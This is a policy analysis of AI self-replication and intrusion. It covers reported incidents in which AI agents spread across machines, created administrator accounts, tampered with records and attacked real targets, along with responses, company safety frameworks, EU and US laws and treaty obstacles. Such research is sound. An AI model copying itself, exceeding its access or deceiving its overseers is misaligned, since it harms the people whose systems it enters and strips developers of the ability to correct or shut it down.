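A developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of its safeguards. It can no longer keep the weights secret, see what users do with the model, or switch it off. Users can also remove the model's refusal training, which Forkast reported is easier than many people assume.

Qwen3.5-122B refused most of its orders in Palisade's tests. Such refusals may discourage a casual user or keep an agent from agreeing to a harmful request during ordinary work, but they won't stop someone determined enough to retrain the model.

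With an open-weight model, the operator's safeguards depend on who the operator is. A careful company can isolate and monitor the model just as well as a closed one, but someone who wants it to spread will do neither, and a copy that has installed itself on a hijacked machine has no legitimate operator. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is also of little use in these cases, because it came from a harness and instructions that a person who downloads a model can leave out.

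| Safeguard | Closed model | Open-weight model run by a careful company | Open-weight model run by an attacker, or by nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse and stop | Yes | Yes, unless the company changes it | Removable |
| Secret weights | Yes | No | No |
| Developer's monitoring and shutdown | Yes | No | No |
| Operator's isolation and monitoring | If the operator uses them | Yes | No |
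| Provider's checks and power to cut off service | Yes | On rented machines | On rented machines |
| Target's own defences | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the worst case, only computing providers and the targets can still stop the model. The developer's most important safeguard is therefore the decision whether to release it. Before deciding, the developer can test what the model could do if someone removed its refusals. If the model can then break into ordinary company networks or install itself on new machines, no correction made after release will reach every copy.

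Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack, and the same model installed models across imitation household devices in Zhou and Freeman's experiment. A ban on releasing models with these abilities would also have deprived Hugging Face of that tool, and closed models could replace it only if they were available to verified defenders. Small organisations would gain least from open weights, because they often lack the hardware or staff to run a large model during an attack.

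### After a copy or an intruder is found

A developer may find it hard to stop everything, even on its own machines. On 20 July OpenAI shut down six programs the agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts they had created, and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. It also began rebuilding the whole compromised cluster. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using the affected family of models was shut down, but six days later they found another version of the model still running.

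Because OpenAI owned these machines and had extensive logs, it could move the saved versions of the model to restricted storage, delete the copies left elsewhere and begin changing the encryption keys. It also stopped other models derived from the main one, which was sensible because they might have inherited the same fault.

None of these measures work if a copy is running its own weights on a stranger's computer. Someone has to find the machine and persuade its owner or the rental company to disconnect it. A developer that broke in to delete the copy without permission from the owner or a court would itself be committing an intrusion. If the machine is abroad, getting permission may take far longer than making another copy.

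Besides deleting the program, the owner has to secure the system against another break-in. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected passwords and keys. Without these steps, the intruder or another copy might get back in, as later agents did at OpenAI by using material left in storage. Investigators should save evidence before they rebuild a machine, because its files may show where other copies went.

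A rogue AI system is harder to identify when responders don't know that an AI is behind the attack. In 2025 the research organisation RAND asked participants to play senior US officials facing a worldwide cyberattack. A week into the game, they learned that the attack came from uncontrolled AI agents spreading through global computer networks. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reported that finding out who was behind the attack became a key need for participants, because the answer would shape how they treated other countries. A government that blamed a rival state for a rogue agent's attack could start a conflict and lose time it needed to find the agent's copies.

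If copies had spread around the world, only drastic options would remain. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer examined three that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools used against the rogue system. The first two would also disrupt hospitals, payments and the defenders' own communications. The third would release more software to act on other people's computers, which would require permission or a legal exception. Vermeer deliberately left out more local measures, such as disconnecting individual machines, which would be better while there were still few copies.

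Once the copies have stopped, the developer has to find the cause before it runs the model again. METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the behaviour. They could also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A full investigation could take weeks or months. A regulator that had withdrawn a system under Russell's proposal would need much the same evidence before letting it back on the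 market, since a new version trained in the same way might repeat the behaviour.

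## What company policies and laws require

No AI law in force in Europe or the United States automatically requires a system to be withdrawn if it copies itself or breaks into another computer. The most detailed rules on either danger came first from the companies that build the models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks then served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The companies' decisions about what counts as a danger can therefore affect the law, and since 2023 the largest companies have given self-replication less weight.

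### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling dangerous models. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. A model reached level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate by itself. For replication, Anthropic set the threshold at a 50% success rate across a list of test tasks, with nobody trying to stop the model.

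Anthropic could still sell a model that reached level 3, but it first had to protect the weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them, and expert testers had to find no risk of catastrophe. It also promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Replication thus triggered more protection, whereas Russell wanted it to lead to a product's removal from the market.

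In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint", which would lead to further tests and faster preparation but not automatically to stronger safeguards. The company said it had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold in place while it studied the threats. It now believed that a model with those abilities, at the level first considered, did not need level 3 protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined the checkpoint as the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It mentioned replication only in brackets, as an example of other abilities that might deserve attention. It listed cyberattacks separately for "ongoing assessment", without a threshold.

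A complete rewrite in February 2026 removed the checkpoint too. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns automated research, and one concerns misaligned AI systems in positions where they could commit serious sabotage. None is specifically about replication or hacking. Air and colleagues write that the 2026 version dropped replication from the thresholds for level 3, but replication had already lost that status in 2024.

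The company still assesses the danger. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic examined eight pathways to sabotage, including a model taking its own weights out of the company and a lasting rogue deployment inside it. But to meet the threshold for sabotage, the damage must make a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. A model that set up one secret copy on a rented server would break Russell's rule but might fall far short of Anthropic's threshold.

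A company's safeguards against hacking can go beyond what its policy requires. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of staff working on its safeguards against misuse before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. None of the four thresholds in its policy required this for cyberattacks, so the company could relax those safeguards without breaking a rule it had set for itself.

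Anthropic also weakened the promise behind the thresholds. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development. This is a serious argument, but it supports a rule that binds every developer. Anthropic agrees, writing that outside bodies governing all the relevant developers would probably be the best way to put its recommendations into effect.

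*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the 2024 version, objected that apart from the note in brackets, the policy contained nothing about models exfiltrating their own weights. It also objected that the old policy covered "containment", which includes both a model escaping and someone stealing it, while the new one covered only security. The intrusions of 2026 support this criticism, because nobody stole Claude's weights in those tests and the danger came from what the model did with an open connection.

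### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous abilities into tracked and research categories. For a tracked category, OpenAI sets thresholds, tests its major models against them, and must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that crosses one. For a research category, it studies the danger and develops tests. Replication belonged to a tracked category called Model Autonomy until April 2025, when OpenAI split that category. It kept tracking self-improvement but moved "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" to the research categories. It considered the threat models, which describe how the ability would lead to harm, too immature for tracking. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it was working on both the threat models and better tests.

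OpenAI tracks an ability only if it offers a plausible route to severe harm that OpenAI can measure. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also have been impossible with the tools of 2021, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Self-replication fits this last criterion well, and it has become easier to measure since Palisade's experiments in 2026. It fits the severity criterion least well, because a copy that sits idle does no harm.

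OpenAI's definition narrows the gap somewhat, because the research category covers only replication that causes severe harm "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". If a model hacks into new machines to copy itself, as Palisade's agents did, the cybersecurity thresholds can apply, but they do not cover a model that rents servers or persuades people to copy it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, wanted replication tracked at the top level. He disagreed that it is worrying only when someone can name the specific harm that comes with it, and he thought it was "doomed" to defend only against moves one can describe in detail. Another outside review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, supported the research categories but raised the concern that models would undermine safeguards in ways that are hard to notice.

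Mowshowitz's argument is strong when the harm cannot be undone, because a company that waits for a mature threat model may not get the chance to correct its mistake. But the argument doesn't give OpenAI a level to test for. Russell's rule avoids this problem by forbidding the copying itself, so nobody has to predict what the copies would do.

Google DeepMind made a similar change in February 2025, when it dropped a threshold from its *Frontier Safety Framework*. That threshold, in the first version from May 2024, was the ability to acquire resources and use them to run more copies of the model on rented hardware. The third version, from September 2025, has a threshold for help with very damaging cyberattacks. It also has exploratory thresholds for reasoning and stealth that might let a model undermine human control, and these could apply to a model that was planning to copy itself.

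| Company framework | Self-replication | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No threshold, but covered in risk reports | No threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Research category | Tracked, with "High" and "Critical" thresholds |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No separate threshold | Threshold for help with severe attacks |

### How a "Critical" model went on sale

OpenAI's treatment of Astra is the best test so far of how a company threshold works in practice. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal.

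On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out for Astra. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

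Under the framework, OpenAI had to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met the Critical standard. OpenAI reported that it had delayed parts of Astra's development. It paused training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra took no part, and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August it restarted a large training run that it had held back for longer. An outsider can't easily tell whether OpenAI followed the rule, because that depends on when the new safeguards were good enough, which OpenAI decided itself. An internal group of company leaders makes recommendations, senior executives accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process.

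OpenAI also decided for itself how much protection was enough. In tests with requests designed to get round its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to stop the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI judged that the safeguards together "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and it limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. This standard is much less strict than Russell's ban on attempts, though it may well be a sensible way to release a useful product.

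OpenAI's framework also allows the company to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. A red line has no such exception, because one company's violation would not make another's acceptable.

### What the laws require

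The European Union's AI Act mentions self-replication only in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties. Recital 110 lists offensive cyber capabilities and the risk of models "making copies of themselves" as examples of what it calls systemic risks from general-purpose models. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate and secure the model, assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents.

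A code of practice published in July 2025 explains the requirements of the EU's AI Act in more detail, and companies may sign it to show that they comply. Signatories must assess the risks of large cyberattacks and of losing control of a model. The code lists self-replication as one source of loss of control. Signatories must also send a first report to the EU's AI Office within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include a model exfiltrating its own weights. This is the rule in force that comes closest to requiring companies to report self-replication.

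The Act also allows Russell's sanction but doesn't require it. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On the Act's timetable, the power to fine providers of general-purpose models began in August 2026. The Commission has to weigh the risk in each case, so even a proven break-in would not automatically lead to withdrawal.

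The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which leaves a large gap for incidents like the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents in that attack ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model, so the Act's duties probably did not apply to that model. They could apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the other agents.

California's SB 53, a transparency law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Possible causes include a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. Developers must also send the state government summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The European law tends to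 miss these models.

The duty to report incidents under SB 53 is narrower. Developers normally have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The theft or escape of weights, or a loss of control, counts only if someone dies or is injured, so a model that merely copied itself to a stranger's server would fall outside both categories. It might have to be reported under another category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That category might also cover the agents that tampered with their records at OpenAI, though the company could argue that the tampering did not make a catastrophe more likely.

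SB 53 makes a company's own framework partly enforceable, because a developer that breaks its published promises can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company deletes a threshold from its framework, California can no longer enforce it. This applies less directly to Anthropic, which says in a footnote that it handles SB 53's definitions in a separate compliance document.

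New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the law takes effect in January 2027. The bill legislators first passed in June 2025 was much closer to Russell's proposal. It would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it listed the escape of a model's weights among the incidents to report. The amendments Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated before signing removed the ban on deployment.

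| Rule | Forbids either behaviour | Requires assessment beforehand | Requires a report afterwards | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's proposal | Yes, including attempts | Yes, proof before sale | Not specified | Immediate withdrawal, and a fine of 10% of revenue |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | No | Yes, for both | Yes, for serious incidents | Possible withdrawal, and fines of up to 3% of turnover |
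| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, as causes of catastrophe | Only for certain severe incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Much as in California | Much as in California, within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

For a hypothetical company with $20 billion in annual revenue, Russell's fine would be $2 billion and the European maximum would be $600 million. California's maximum for one violation would be $1 million, less than the company takes in every half hour. A fine that small may embarrass the company, but it won't make it redesign its models.

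Only one of these measures would ban systems outright, and it has not become law. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI. Like the scientists' line from Beijing, the ban on traits would apply before a system had done anything wrong. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI systems that people already use. Russell's rule is less open to this objection, because a model that can hack would remain legal if its developer could show that it won't break into other computers.

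### Whether anyone has ordered a withdrawal

No regulator has publicly ordered a company to withdraw an AI model for copying itself or breaking into a computer. The closest case was in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to take two models offline for a different reason.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Three days later the US government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way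 to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified some software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Nobody accused the model of breaking into anything, and finding a flaw is not by itself an attempt to break in.

Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons for the order. It tested other models, including some much weaker ones, and found that many could identify the same flaws and all could write the same demonstration. It argued that if the government treated every narrow way past a safeguard like this, no leading company could release a new model. Anthropic has a product to defend, and the letter gave no details of the government's concern. But other researchers can check whether weaker models find the same flaws. If those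 models do, the order removed very little danger.

The models became available again after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. The Department of Commerce then lifted the controls, and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July, after nearly three weeks (Willison, 2026).

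The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The order also answers a practical question about Russell's sanction by showing that a government can get a closed model off the market within hours, even one with hundreds of millions of users. But the United States lacked a suitable law. The government used a power over exports to deal with a safety concern, without a published standard that Anthropic could meet or contest. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A rule against break-ins would supply part of the missing standard, because both sides could argue about whether a particular act had occurred.

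Later events make the order look odd. Within five weeks of Fable 5's return, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had disclosed that Mythos 5 had attacked real people and organisations during tests. These attacks were much closer to what Russell wanted to punish than the Amazon researchers' finding was, but no public order to withdraw the model followed. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI announced that it was recalling a commercial model because of the summer's incidents. OpenAI shut down its unreleased research model, but its 1 September account did not mention withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol.

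One argument for leaving those models on sale is that customers used versions with the cyber safeguards that the testers had left off. That is not a defence under Russell's rule. A regulator could reasonably have suspended the models until the companies showed that the commercial versions would not do the same. Instead, the companies investigated and decided for themselves, with outside help they had agreed to.

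### Obstacles to an international rule

The campaigners want a treaty because a national ban would not stop a copy from running in another country. The hardest part would be verification. A government that promised to prevent AI break-ins would have to let others check, which would be harder than counting missiles because, from outside, a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one serving a chatbot. A state could also show inspectors a well-behaved version of a model and keep another version elsewhere.

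Checking for violations after the fact is no easier. Hugging Face learned whose model had attacked it only because OpenAI came forward, and a government whose AI agents had broken into a foreign network would have much less reason to admit it. A treaty would therefore have to require its members to preserve and share records, which intelligence agencies would resist.

Anthropic suggests that countries should at least harmonise their standards of evidence, so that developers do not move to wherever the standards are most lenient. That would help where governments are willing to regulate their own companies. More ambitiously, Anthropic's policy proposes that developers secure their weights against the strongest attackers outside any credible safety regime, but that developers inside it need not treat one another as threats. Members could then spend less on guarding against each other. But they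 would have to trust one another not to steal weights, and stealing them usually involves the kind of intrusion that the treaty would ban.

The second obstacle to a treaty is that states themselves hack other computers. The EU's AI Act already exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A treaty with the same exemption would not cover some of the most capable attackers, but the major powers would probably refuse to join without it.

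Governments might find it easier to agree on restricting self-replication than espionage. An intelligence agency gains from breaking into a rival's network, but it has much less to gain from a program that spreads by itself and can't be recalled, because the copies could reach its own country's hospitals and banks. A first treaty could therefore ban states from releasing AI systems that copy themselves beyond their operators' control, and leave espionage for later. Some governments might still want such a weapon as a threat, and verifying that they had not built one would be just as hard.

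Open-weight models limit what even a well-verified treaty could achieve. Some can already copy themselves onto weakly defended machines, and their weights would stay public whatever governments signed. For future models, the parties would have to stop the release of weights above some level of ability, and a single country outside the treaty could undo this by letting its developers publish. The June order, an American export control on Claude, had the same problem on a small scale. It had no effect on who could use Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which was one of the models that could find the same flaws as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests.
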